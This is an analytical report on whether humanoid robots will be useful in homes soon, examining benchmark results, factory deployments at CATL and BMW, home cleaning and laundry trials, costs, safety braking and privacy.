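The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But in 90 attempts to put one dish into the dishwasher rack, the models succeeded only five times, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

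Household chores were among the tasks with the worst results, even though they sound easier than playing a melody or solving a sum. A piano key stays in place and only needs a push, whereas a plate has to go between the prongs of a rack at the right angle, and a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it. Simulators also handle cloth badly, so the simulation could have caused some of the laundry failures.

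### Fine movements

The *EgoScale* experiment, with its score of 0.55, is still the closest recent test of the bottle-cap task Gao mentioned. Plugging in a charger is similar because the robot has to line up two parts precisely while they touch.

When Yu and colleagues compared their large VLA with a small one at this task, nearly all of the improvement was in aligning and inserting the plug. Reaching for it and picking it up were already reliable. The large model's nine successful attempts took a median of 114 seconds, which is quick for a robot but slow enough that most people would do the task themselves.

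The same model did much worse at harder two-handed tasks in simulation, where the objects and surroundings were changed at random. It succeeded in 15.3% of attempts at unlocking a tablet computer and 14.0% at moving the rings of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. No version of the model succeeded in more than 1.3% of attempts at an assembly task. Each version had 100 demonstrations of each task to learn from.

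Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-6 Astra's errors. Failures to grasp or keep hold of an object were the most common overall, but misalignment was the main problem in tasks with tight tolerances. The model recovered from misalignment less often than from a failed grasp. When a robot misses a cup, its empty hand is easy to see, but a plug a millimetre out of place looks almost the same as one about to go in.

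In contrast, the model handled the wrong object, or objects in the wrong order, in only 0.2% of its failed actions. This figure somewhat understates such errors, because the judge compared each action with the model's own stated intention. If the model intended to pick up the wrong cup and did so, the action counted as a success. Still, the result suggests that understanding the request is becoming a smaller problem than carrying it out.

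### Unfamiliar tasks and general-purpose models

The other difficulty Gao named was tasks the robot hasn't seen before. VLAs are still weak at these, as their results in the open part of *RoboColosseum* show. The newest evidence of progress comes from general-purpose AI models that control the robot directly or write programs for it.

Nguyen and colleagues compared general-purpose models with VLAs on 901 unfamiliar tasks. The general-purpose model got further in 394, the VLA in 265, and they tied in 242. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made 12 and 11 percentage points more progress than the VLAs, while Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less.

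Models that write programs have scored higher on standard tests. One completed 68.0% of 1,260 attempts on the RoboDojo benchmark, and 83.7% when it could reuse skills it had saved earlier, according to *HexaShell* (2026). Another, described in *RoboAuto* (2026), averaged 87.4% across 83 test settings, many of them from a benchmark that changes familiar scenes. Yu and colleagues' large VLA averaged 45.1% on three sets of changed scenes from that benchmark. The comparison isn't exact, because *RoboAuto* searches for a program that works in each setting, whereas the VLA received no further training.

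These results count against Spirit AI's argument. Some general-purpose models, trained mostly on plentiful text, images and computer code, already match or beat models trained on thousands of hours of robot data. If they continue to improve at this rate, robots could learn to attempt unfamiliar tasks with much less robot data than Gao's forecast implies. Mid-2027 would then look like a realistic date for his milestone.

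It would help less in homes. The general-purpose models did no better than the same 13% in real places, and they failed at the dishwasher and laundry tasks even in simulation. They are also slow. Yu and colleagues note that a model that reasons about each movement and reviews the result takes a long time to make each decision and costs more to run.

### Conditions the tests leave out

In all of these tests, someone puts the objects back in place before each new attempt. In a home, a robot's mistakes carry over to later tasks. If it leaves a cup too near the edge of the counter at breakfast, the cup is still there when it wipes the counter in the evening.

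Yakefu and colleagues report that the two cheaper of their four types of arm fail considerably more often than the others. When an arm fails, the organisers cancel the attempt, repair the arm and carry on, so the breakdown doesn't count against the robot. Household robots will probably need cheap hardware too, and a breakdown at home would leave the family without a working robot until a technician came.

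People and pets are missing from nearly all the tests, except as bystanders in some of the public places that *RoboColosseum* used. In a home, a toddler may take the cup while the robot is reaching for it, or a cat may lie down in the laundry basket. A robot that would have succeeded in an empty room must then also avoid hurting them, and a success rate doesn't measure whether it does.

None of the tests has run long enough to measure rare accidents. To show with 95% confidence that a robot causes fewer than one accident a year, a company would need about three robot-years of normal household use without an accident. It could collect that much use in one day with about 1,100 robots in 1,100 homes, but a one-day test would not show the effects of worn grippers or cameras that have slowly shifted out of position.

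## Records of humanoid robots at work in factories

A humanoid robot in a factory can spend months doing one job in one place, so it avoids most of the variety that makes household work hard. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the π0.5 model 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded on the spot with the same robot, it succeeded in 84–94% of attempts. At half a minute each, a hundred demonstrations take less than an hour to record. If a lack of data were the main obstacle to useful robots, factories should already be using them in large numbers. The record of humanoid robots in factories is therefore a good way to check for other obstacles.

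### Why factories suit robots

Factories have advantages besides needing less data. Engineers can change the workplace to suit the robot by bolting down racks so that parts always arrive in the same position, keeping the lighting constant and keeping the floor clear. They can also train staff and fence them off from moving arms. Few families would rebuild their kitchen for a robot, and they can't train a toddler to keep a safe distance from it.

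Repetition also makes reliability easy to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, its maker needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. A robot that does the same job 720 times a shift can make that many attempts in a little over four shifts. One that unloads a dishwasher once a day would need about eight years. Its maker could shorten that by pooling results from many homes, but each home is different.

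A factory manager can compare the price of a robot with the wages paid for the same job, and the robot's maker gets recordings of real work. Han told KrASIA in 2025 that the best training data would eventually come from the robots Spirit AI had shipped, and he gave this as a reason for the company to build its own hardware. Spirit AI's agreement with the German engineering group Bosch covers data collection as well as industrial deployment, according to CnTechPost's *Spirit AI partners with Bosch to accelerate embodied AI deployment in China* (2026).

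### Han's order of customers

In the same interview, 36Kr asked Han about the order of customers some investors had suggested: government first, then businesses, then consumers. He called it a fair assessment, saying that government projects often exist to support the industry and can choose safe, controlled settings. But consumers are the largest market and government the smallest, so a company that sells only to its easiest customers will stay small.

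Han thought car makers were poor first customers because machines already do most of the work on their lines and the jobs left to people tend to be complicated. He called it "just too ambitious" to put two immature technologies, humanoid bodies and embodied AI, to work on a very complex task. Tesla could try it because it owns the factory. Han thought parts suppliers, such as battery plants, made more sense.

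KrASIA's *Inside Spirit AI's quest to deploy humanoid robots in automotive factories* reported in late 2024 that a fund started by Li Ping, co-founder of the battery maker CATL, had led one of Spirit AI's early funding rounds. CATL and JD.com may well find the robots useful, but orders from a company's own backers are weaker evidence of demand than orders from companies with no stake in it.

BMW picked its body shop for a humanoid trial partly because the area was already highly automated and the staff were used to new technology, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Physical AI Arrives*. This doesn't really contradict Han. Parts arrive on time and in the right position on an automated line, which makes it a good place for a trial, but it may be a poor market because few jobs remain. BMW's next pilot, which uses a different humanoid, AEON, at the Leipzig plant, fits his advice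 better. BMW Group planned to start AEON on high-voltage battery assembly and component manufacturing in summer 2026.

Sales have so far followed a different order from the one Gao and Han describe. Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) gives the breakdown:

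| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% |
| Data production and research | 27% |
| Service and guidance | About 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% |

About 5,900 humanoid robots went into research and the production of data for future robots, compared with about 3,900 in manufacturing and logistics together. Han was partly right about government, since several of China's large robot training centres have state support.

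### Plugging in cables at CATL

Spirit AI's best-known deployment is at CATL's battery plant in Luoyang, in central China. CATL announced in December 2025 that a Moz1 robot it calls Xiao Mo was doing the final functional test of finished battery packs. The robot has to connect high-voltage test plugs to set positions on each pack, according to Yicai Global's *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant*.

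The job is hard to automate because the plugs are on the ends of wire harnesses, which are bundles of flexible cable. A conventional industrial robot repeats a programmed path to within a fraction of a millimetre, which works for a rigid part in a fixed holder. But a cable hangs a little differently every time, so the plug's position varies, and the cable can bend instead of moving forward when the robot pushes. The sockets are also in different places on different battery models.

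The Moz1 uses its cameras to find the plug and socket and corrects its movements as it goes. All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots in Battery Production at CATL* describes how the robot adjusts its force while inserting or removing a harness, so that the plug seats firmly without damage, then checks the connection and reports anything unusual. The task doesn't require human-like hands. It also suits a company that trains mostly on real recordings, because current software simulates cables poorly.

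CATL reports that more than 99% of connections succeed and that the robot works about as fast as an experienced person, according to Gasgoo's *CATL brings humanoid robots onto battery lines in scale manufacturing*. When it is less busy, the robot inspects wiring. All About Industries also quotes CATL as saying that the daily workload has tripled compared with manual labour. Since the robot is no faster than a person, this probably means it works three shifts instead of one.

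Another published result is hard to reconcile with a success rate of just over 99%. Zhang and Xing report in *Spirit AI Secures Nearly CNY 2 Billion in Funding* that the robot completed nearly a thousand batteries with "zero-fault mass production". If 1% of connections failed and each battery needed only one connection, the chance of completing that many without a failure would be less than one in 10,000. Either the true success rate was at least about 99.7%, or "zero-fault" means that the robot or a worker corrected every bad connection before the battery left the line. The second explanation seems more likely, and correcting failures on the line may be good enough for CATL.

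A thousand batteries is also a small number for the world's largest battery maker. Even if each battery needed ten connections, a robot working at the pace of BMW's would finish them in about 14 ten-hour shifts, or nearly three working weeks. Caixin's *CATL Tests Humanoid Robots on Battery Production Lines* (2025) described the project as testing and as a "cautious push" into industrial robotics. That description was probably more accurate in December 2025 than "scale manufacturing".

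### One failure in a hundred

BMW has published a count of operations that can be used to estimate what a 1% failure rate means over a working day. At its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a humanoid called Figure 02, built by the American company Figure AI, positioned sheet-metal parts for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in ten months, over about 1,250 operating hours, according to BMW Group. That is about 72 parts an hour, or 720 in a ten-hour shift.

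At that pace, different success rates would have these effects:

| Success rate | Failures per ten-hour shift | Time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7 | 1.4 hours |
| 99.9% | 0.7 | 14 hours |
| 99.99% | 0.07 | 139 hours, or 14 shifts |

Zhang Zhizheng of Galbot told China Daily that factories demand the standards in the last two rows of the table. CATL's figure of "over 99%" guarantees only the first row. Galbot sells to factories and has a joint venture with a Bosch unit, so it is in a position to know what factories require, but it also has some reason to advertise a standard that competitors may miss.

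Whether seven failures a shift are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. If the robot notices a loose plug and tries again, the line loses a few seconds. If a worker has to come over, one person could still look after ten robots, but would get a call about every eight minutes. At a 99.9% success rate, the same person would get seven calls a shift and could do another job in between. If each failure stopped the line, a 99% success rate would be far too low, because failures add up across stations as they do across the steps of a household chore. With 20 such robots in a row, almost one battery in five would be held up by a failure at one or more stations.

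Mistakes are easier to correct at CATL's station than in welding. The station is at the end of the line, the robot checks its own connections, and a plug that isn't seated properly can be removed and reinserted. In welding, a badly placed part may become a permanent part of the car.

Factory tasks therefore vary less than household tasks but must be done more reliably. π0.5 failed 6–16% of the time on tasks it had practised in one place. That rate would have to fall by a factor of at least six to match CATL's figure, and by a factor of at least 60 to reach a 99.9% success rate. Recording more demonstrations of the same job is unlikely to be enough, because the gains from repetition shrink quickly. Spirit AI's answer, according to KrASIA's 2024 report, is reinforcement learning on the real task.

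Zhang's answer is billions of data points, but he didn't define a data point, so it is unclear whether factories face the same shortage as homes. If a data point is a single camera image, and a camera takes 30 a second, a billion is only about 9,300 hours of video, a small part of what Spirit AI already has.

### Tens of robots or several hundred

In *Spirit AI founder sees robot brain breakthrough by 2027*, Reuters reported "tens" of Moz1 robots on production lines at CATL and JD.com. AInauten's *China's Spirit AI bets on smarter robot brains*, a short summary of an interview Han gave Bloomberg a month earlier, puts the number of units deployed in China at several hundred. The larger figure is the older one, so growth can't explain the difference.

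The two numbers probably count different things. Reuters counted robots at two named customers, while the Bloomberg figure covers the whole country and is accompanied by examples of office tasks, such as delivering paper and shredding documents. The Bloomberg figure may also include robots at research centres, in showrooms or in Spirit AI's own training rooms, which would fit industry-wide shipments. If so, both figures could be right, and factory robots would be a minority of the total.

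Even "tens" may overstate the factory work. JD.com is mainly a retailer, and Zhang and Xing describe its Spirit AI robots as explaining and demonstrating products to shoppers. Demonstrating a coffee machine is an easy kind of commercial service work, the stage Gao expects in about 2028. But Zheng Xiaodan, who runs embodied AI at JD.com's retail business, told China Securities Journal in August 2026 that the group also has more than 3,600 warehouses with many jobs that robots could do, though their pace and accuracy still need to improve.

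### Other robots on the line

BMW's trial was the longest of the deployments with published figures. The robot ran for 1,250 hours and handled 90,000 parts, an average of one every 50 seconds. The parts went into more than 30,000 cars, about three per car. BMW describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, which would total over 2,000 hours in ten months. A slow start, repairs or waiting for the line could account for the difference. BMW Group says it has since moved on to a successor, Figure 03, which has wireless charging to keep it available for longer and soft parts to make it safer.

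Agibot ran a much shorter test at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer in Nanchang, where eight robots loaded, unloaded and moved parts on a tablet-computer line around the clock from 23 to 28 June 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*. If none of them stopped, they worked 1,152 hours between them, nearly as many as BMW's robot did in ten months. Agibot reported placement to within a millimetre and a 100% success rate at telling good products from bad.

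That 100% covers only the sorting decision, and without the number of products it could mean a few hundred or a hundred thousand. Six days is also too short to reveal problems that appear over months, such as worn grippers. The BMW trial is more convincing on wear, and the Agibot test is more convincing on running several robots day and night. A buyer can't tell from either trial's totals how often somebody had to help, which would matter more than the number of hours.

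Agibot's most useful figure is the set-up time, which fell from about four months for the first workstation to one to two weeks for each later copy. Agibot's chief scientist Luo proposed a similar measure of progress, in which each new place should need less new data than the last, but Luo meant places that differ from one another, while copies of a workstation are designed to be alike. A factory can reuse the work of setting up one hard job across many robots, which a household with one sink and one robot can't do.

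Unitree, the maker of the G1, began testing robots with car factories in 2024. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, said they still do only simple assembly. Gasgoo reported in August 2026 that Unitree hasn't rolled them out on a large scale because they are less efficient than people and need retraining for every new task.

Humanoid robots are often criticized as slow. *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker of humanoids, as saying that those in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". The report adds that Chinese humanoids have trouble with cable assembly and inserting small parts, and that most work in small trials at a single point on the line. If CATL's figures are accurate, the Moz1 is well ahead of other humanoids at the kind of task that gives them the most trouble.

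### Against wages

Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker cited by MERICS, calculated that a factory humanoid makes commercial sense at 160,000 yuan, assuming the robot replaces one worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year and the buyer wants to recover the purchase price in two years. The average price is 300,000 to 500,000 yuan.

Large humanoids cost more than small ones. UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids for 820 million yuan in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). That is about 760,000 yuan each, though the revenue may include software and services.

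The same method gives the payback time for other prices and work rates. The table leaves out electricity, repairs and engineers' time, so the real times would be longer.

| Price | Half a worker's speed, one shift | A worker's speed, one shift | A worker's speed, three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 yuan | 4 years | 2 years | 8 months |
| 400,000 yuan | 10 years | 5 years | 1.7 years |
| 760,000 yuan | 19 years | 9.5 years | 3.2 years |

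At today's prices, a robot as slow as UBTech's founder describes can't pay for itself without working nights, and probably can't even if it does. One that works as fast as a person for three shifts a day, as CATL describes, could pay for itself in under two years at the average price, which would give CATL good reason to buy thousands. According to the machine-written digest accompanying Caixin's article, CATL had not disclosed the robot's cost or any wider plans for humanoids in its factories.

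MERICS reports that some Chinese provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of innovative automation projects. A 30% subsidy would reduce the cost of a 400,000-yuan robot to 280,000 yuan, still well above Guotai's threshold. Working hours make a much bigger difference than subsidies, and they again favour factories over homes. A household robot will be idle for most of the night and much of the day, and in most families it will replace unpaid work.

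### Competition from fixed machines

The wage comparison makes humanoids look better than it should because it leaves out industrial robots. Most of these are fixed machines that do a single job precisely, and they can often do work that is regular enough for a humanoid. According to MERICS, China produced 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, compared with 12,800 humanoids.

According to Caixin's digest, battery lines in particular are already highly automated, which leaves little room for humanoids. Han raised the same objection to car makers, but it also applies to the battery makers he preferred as customers. He could reply that the remaining jobs in battery plants, such as plugging in cables, are simple for people but awkward for fixed machines, and that a robot model is worth having for those jobs. But engineers could also redesign the product so that fixed machines could do them. If a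 battery pack had rigid contacts in a standard position, a cheap machine could press a test block against them and would not have to handle a flexible cable.

A robot model doesn't need a humanoid body either, as Han pointed out in 2025 with the example of folding clothes in laundries. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, the Chinese company X Square Robot showed two robot arms with simple grippers sorting parcels of random size, shape and weight. They sorted 1,816 parcels an hour without human control, China Securities Journal reported. That rate isn't fairly comparable with Figure 02's 72 parts an hour, because sorting parcels is easier than loading sheet metal into a welding station. But it shows that a company can sell a good model on two arms bolted to a table, without paying for a torso or wheels.

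Heavy lifting is another use for humanoid robots. CATL has begun using Galbot's S1, which can carry 50 kilograms with its two arms and run for eight hours, according to AutoTechInsight's *CATL partners Galbot to deploy humanoid robots on battery production line*. Few people can lift that much all day, so the S1 can be useful without being more dexterous than a worker.

This record weakens the claim that a lack of data is what keeps robots out of homes. Factory jobs need little variety in their data, yet few humanoids do them. The reasons companies give include speed, price and a shortage of suitable jobs. Zhan Kun, who runs Agibot's supply chain, told reporters that the main bottleneck was finding more commercially viable uses. Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026) reports that a growing number of industrial robot installers at the World Artificial Intelligence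 Conference in July called the data shortage merely the most superficial problem.

Gao could answer that the factory problems ultimately come from a lack of data. A model trained on enough real-world data wouldn't need retraining for each new task, as Unitree's does, or four months to learn its first workstation. That reply is fair on set-up time but weaker on price, and fixed machines would remain cheaper for regular work however good the model became.

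### What a household robot could learn from a battery line

If "tens" of factory robots means 50, and each works 20 hours a day for 300 days a year, they record 300,000 hours of data annually, more than Spirit AI's entire collection in February 2026. Measured in hours, this would contribute a lot to ending the shortage.

Nearly all of the factory data would show the same few movements in the same place. In the Tsinghua pouring experiment, the score stopped improving after about 200 demonstrations, and a robot working at Figure 02's pace would pass that number in under three hours. Shi and colleagues got their worst results from recordings made in few places. A year of recordings of a robot plugging in battery packs would probably do very little to help a robot find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen.

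Factory data could help more with the robot's hands, because it can include the force measurements that human video lacks. A robot that seats plugs has to sense or infer how hard it is pushing and whether the plug has gone in. The same skill would be useful for plugging in a charger and perhaps for screwing on a bottle cap.

Factory robots also produce recordings of real failures, which Han says are missing from most training data. Fifty robots each making 720 connections a shift would make 36,000 in total, and at a 99% success rate about 360 would fail. Engineers could use these recordings to teach the model what a failed connection looks like and how to recover from it. Most of the failures would involve the same type of plug, but a crooked plug looks and feels much the same in a living room.

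Han told KrASIA that Spirit AI could use other companies' recordings for pretraining but not for fine-tuning, because their machines have different sensors and specifications. The same problem would limit the use of Spirit AI's own factory data if its household robot had different hands or cameras from the Moz1. A robot for homes will probably need cheaper hands or cameras.

Shops and cafés may be better training grounds than factories. At the Beijing conference, the start-up Wujie Power ran a café in which a wheeled robot carried coffee to the tables, cleared them, cleaned up and put the chairs back. Its founder, Zhang Yufeng, told China Securities Journal that a café changes constantly but is still fairly orderly, which suits training robots on long tasks, and that the data from such places deserves as much attention as the orders. The robot handles the same cups and chairs every day, as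 it would in a factory, but customers leave them in different places, as a family would. If robots take on such jobs from about 2028, as Gao expects, they could record a lot of work around people who haven't been trained to keep out of their way.

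## Trials and sales of robots in private homes

Gao estimates that humanoid robots will enter homes in 2034 at the earliest. But in 2026 a family in Beijing could already hire a robot for an afternoon, and a family in the United States could order a humanoid for $20,000. Whether these robots contradict the estimate depends on what they do in the home and how much help they need.

### A cleaner and a robot for 149 yuan

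Since March 2026 the Chinese household-help platform 58.com has offered human cleaners in Beijing and Shenzhen who bring a robot. The robot, the Quanta X1 Pro, has wheels, cameras and two arms with claws. It comes from X Square, the company that showed the parcel-sorting arms in Beijing. According to AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026), three hours cost 149 yuan ($22), and about 200 households had used the service by June.

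Accounts of the cleaning robot's abilities differ widely. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* describes a robot that wipes surfaces and cleans a cat's litter box in "a single, fluid operation", and lists sweeping among the robot's jobs. Hu (2026), in *China’s X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen*, reported on a visit that the news outlet Yicai had booked. The robot took about six minutes to arrange four books, could not sweep or mop, and seemed to have trouble responding to unexpected events. A poor network connection can make its movements shaky, which suggests that part of its control runs outside the robot.

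AFP's reporters watched the robot pick up rubbish and take several minutes to fold a pair of trousers. Tan Pei, the customer, called it "not that perfect" but was surprised at how well the trousers turned out. Lin Meiqiong, the cleaner, who scrubbed the floor while the robot folded, said it had reduced her workload "a bit".

Neither reporter mentions remote operators, but an X Square engineer helped AFP's robot into the flat, and a safety supervisor accompanied Yicai's. The customer gets a cleaner, a robot and a supervisor for about the usual price of a cleaner, so X Square is probably not offering the service for the fees. The supervisor told Hu that the service had received more than 400 orders, mostly from people interested in robots, such as content creators and parents who wanted their children to see one at work. That is twice the number of households AFP reported, though some may have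 ordered more than once.

### Breakfast in a model apartment

GigaAI, a company in Wuhan, has a wheeled humanoid called the SeeLight S1. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes an S1 making breakfast in under eight minutes. The robot picked up bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served the meal. A second S1 took clothes from a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe.

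All of this happened in a model apartment of about 150 square metres, where the robots had learned the chores in less than a month of on-site training. These conditions are closer to the practised tasks in *RoboColosseum* than to work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Shen and Du also wrote that the first 100 robots "have entered household testing", but later in the same article GigaAI's chief scientist says that real households will join in the third quarter. *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026), published by China Daily a day later, described the 100-home trial as a plan, and AFP expected it in the autumn. So "household testing" in June probably meant the model apartment. No results from the 100 homes are known.

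GigaAI's promotional video is more ambitious, showing the S1 making the bed, cooking tomatoes with eggs, cleaning the toilet and feeding the fish, though the robot had to succeed at each chore only once for the video. Shen and Du mention customers of robot housekeeping services who waited over ten minutes for one folded garment or saw a robot spill water while reaching for a mug, but they don't connect these complaints with the S1. GigaAI plans to give the next model, the S2, a longer battery life and a smaller chassis for compact kitchens and bathrooms. This suggests that the S1 is too big for some homes, which more training data won't fix.

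### Laundry in 20 American homes

The best results so far come from Sunday, an American start-up whose wheeled robot, Memo, folds laundry. Sunday published them on 4 December 2026, and *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reported them the same day. Over several weeks in the autumn, Memo did 121 folding sessions in 20 homes that were new to it and handled 1,860 garments. It worked without remote control 99.8% of the time, and Sunday counted no hardware failures.

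These are the company's own figures, but an earlier test makes them believable. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), which introduced the robot's model in July, reports 785 attempts in unfamiliar rooms, graded by two rounds of annotators. Memo succeeded in 99.1% of them, at a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment. This is a striking result for cloth, since soft objects were among the worst categories on Table30. Sunday used no recordings from the test homes to achieve it.

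At July's average speed, 1,860 garments take about 70 hours, so operators would have been in control for roughly eight minutes in total. Interventions averaged under three minutes each, so there were probably at least three. The share of time under operator control doesn't measure how many garments came out wrong, but at July's failure rate, about 17 would have.

The clean hardware record covers only 70 hours of folding, an average of three and a half hours in each of 20 homes, while BMW's robot worked for 1,250 hours. Zero failures in 70 hours is statistically compatible with a breakdown about every 23 hours.

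Memo's job in these homes was narrow. Sunday's July test left out socks, underwear and bras. A typical session of 15 garments would take over half an hour, which matters little if the owner is doing something else. One commenter on Sunday's announcement asked whether the robot could do anything besides fold, such as iron, make beds or bring in the washing. Sunday is training the model to vacuum, put toys away and make coffee, but hasn't yet tested those chores to the same standard. The company had also planned for 50 households, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but reached 20.

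### Robots on sale

The Norwegian-American company 1X sells NEO, a two-legged humanoid. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reports that it costs $20,000, or $499 a month, with a $200 deposit, and is due to reach the first American homes at the end of 2026. Operators will steer it at first, because it can't yet work fully on its own. In late October, Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described a robot controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

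It isn't known how many homes have a NEO, how fast it works, how often it fails or what share of its chores an operator does. The operator's share matters most because, at $15 an hour, an operator's wages would use up the monthly subscription in 33 hours, or about an hour a day, leaving nothing to pay for the robot. 1X can't afford to have operators steer its robots for long unless it values the recordings this produces.

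Weave Robotics charges much less for Isaac 1, a robot designed to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms. *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives the price as $7,999, or $449 a month. In July, Weave was taking orders for delivery later in the year. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reported in October on a San Francisco company that offers cleaning by humanoids.

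Many of these companies began with laundry. Ifeng's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), a summary of a Business Insider report, adds Figure AI, which built BMW's robot, to the list and gives two reasons for starting there. The roboticist Ayanna Howard points out that a dropped shirt doesn't break. The robot can also stay in one spot while people bring it the clothes, so it doesn't have to find its way around furniture, pets and children. Folding is hard for a robot's hands, but it avoids many of the problems that make a home harder for robots than a factory.

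The largest orders are for robots that do no housework. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports that UBTech had more than 13,361 pre-orders by July for its U1 series, lifelike humanoids sold as companions from 119,800 yuan ($17,622). Some of those orders may come from businesses, since one version is for commercial use. If any robot in a home counted as "deployment in homes", Gao's eight-year forecast would prove wrong within months.

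### What "useful around the house" could mean

Gao gave Reuters no definition, so it is worth trying a few.

If a robot counts as useful once it can do some chores with a person on hand, robots became useful in 2026. Lin's slightly lighter workload is modest evidence of this, and Memo's folded shirts are stronger evidence. An eight-year estimate for reaching this stage would already be wrong.

A stricter meaning is that the owner can leave the robot alone with several chores and come back to find them done. Memo is close to this for one chore, folding. A company that needed a year for each further chore would have a robot that does nine chores by 2034, and Sunday claims that each one makes the next easier. Eight years looks too long for a robot of this kind, at least in a home without small children. However, folding may be an unusually low-risk chore to start with, since a failed fold wastes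 only a few seconds of the owner's time, while a failed attempt to drain pasta could do much more harm.

The strictest meaning is a robot that does most of the housework, in most homes, without supervision. No robot on sale is close to doing this. This meaning fits Gao's other statements best. On his scale, robots would complete 70–80% of almost any request by around 2029, five years before they reach homes. He must therefore think home use requires either much more reliability or other conditions that have little to do with the model. For this kind of robot, "at least eight years" is a reasonable estimate and could be optimistic.

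People may buy home robots before the robots can do every chore. Howard expects people to buy once a single robot does enough useful jobs, and Sunday argues that a robot that does a few valuable jobs reliably may be more useful than one that does everything 60% of the time. If they are right, home robots will spread gradually as they learn more chores, with no clear year of arrival.

### Force limits and emergency braking

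Some of those other conditions concern safety. According to AsiaOne, Gao told Reuters that Spirit AI's robots have "whole-body force control" and brake automatically when they meet too much force from their surroundings. Such a system generally estimates the force on each joint, from sensors or from the current the motors draw, and compares it with the force the planned movement should need. If the two differ unexpectedly, the arm has hit something and the robot stops.

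Gao called this a baseline, and it has clear weaknesses. The robot reacts only after contact, so if braking takes a twentieth of a second, a hand moving at one metre a second can travel up to five centimetres further, which is a lot when a child's face is in the way. The force limit is also hard to set, because a stuck drawer may need a harder pull than a toddler's arm can safely take. A robot with a low limit will give up on ordinary chores, and one with a high limit can hurt somebody.

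Braking doesn't help with every danger, either. A kettle of boiling water can spill when the arm holding it stops suddenly, and a knife can cut with very little force. Unlike Moz1, which has wheels, a two-legged robot has to keep moving to stay upright, so cutting its power could make it fall on someone nearby.

One solution is to make the robot small. Qiyuan Robotics' Q1 is only 88 centimetres tall and weighs 15 kilograms, partly for safety around children and older people, according to China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026). But the Q1 is for companionship and entertainment. A kitchen worktop is usually about 90 centimetres high, so a robot of that size would have trouble seeing the dishes on it.

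Better hands may reduce some of the risk. Vargas (2026) writes in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands have touch sensors and force control, which should help it hold a glass without crushing it, but that the robot still needs reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores.

Yang Jianfei of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore told AFP that robots still need human supervisors who can press an emergency stop, and that the industry has no recognised safety standards of its own. An international standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014, too early to have been written with robots controlled by a trained model in mind. Engineers can inspect a fixed program for dangerous movements, but a VLA can respond to the same instruction with a different movement in each kitchen, and an update can change all of those movements at once. Such robots need an agreed test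 method, and recording more chores will not provide one.

### Cameras in the bedroom

A household robot can't work without cameras, and its maker wants the recordings. GigaAI promises to collect data only with users' informed consent, and X Square tells customers on its booking page that the robot will record. But Valeria Alessandra Macalupu Chira of Queensland University of Technology told AFP that people don't know where such data goes or "who is looking at that information".

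When a robot is steered remotely, an operator sees the customer's home live. The owner may have agreed to this, but guests and children haven't. More data could ease this privacy problem by making the model more capable, so that it needs fewer operators. To get the data, though, companies must first record many homes. A family that refuses recording may get a robot that works just as well, but the family provides no data for the next version.

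### Price and upkeep

GigaAI's survey found that people would accept a price of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan ($7,388 to about $14,800), China Daily reported. Isaac 1's price is within that range, and NEO's is well above it. UBTech's pre-orders show that some buyers will pay more, at least for a companion robot.

In China, household robots also have to compete with cheap labour. A cleaner who charges 149 yuan for a weekly three-hour visit costs about 7,750 yuan a year, so 100,000 yuan would pay for nearly 13 years of visits, which also include mopping. Robots can compete more easily in the United States, where cleaners charge far more, but one that only folds clothes is still expensive. A family that used Isaac's subscription to fold 200 garments a month would pay about $2.25 per garment.

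Two earlier laundry-folding machines failed commercially. The Japanese maker of Laundroid, which was priced at $16,000, filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and its rival FoldiMate appeared at several trade shows but never reached customers. Ifeng's summary attributes these failures to high cost and poor reliability. Today's robots have one advantage over those machines in that they can learn another chore through a software update.

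Repairs add to the cost. A factory with fifty robots can employ its own technician, but robots in fifty homes would each need a separate visit. UBTech says its companion robots have a battery life of two to four hours, which it calls normal for full-size humanoids. That would be enough for the laundry but not for a full day of housework.

### Home robots as data collectors

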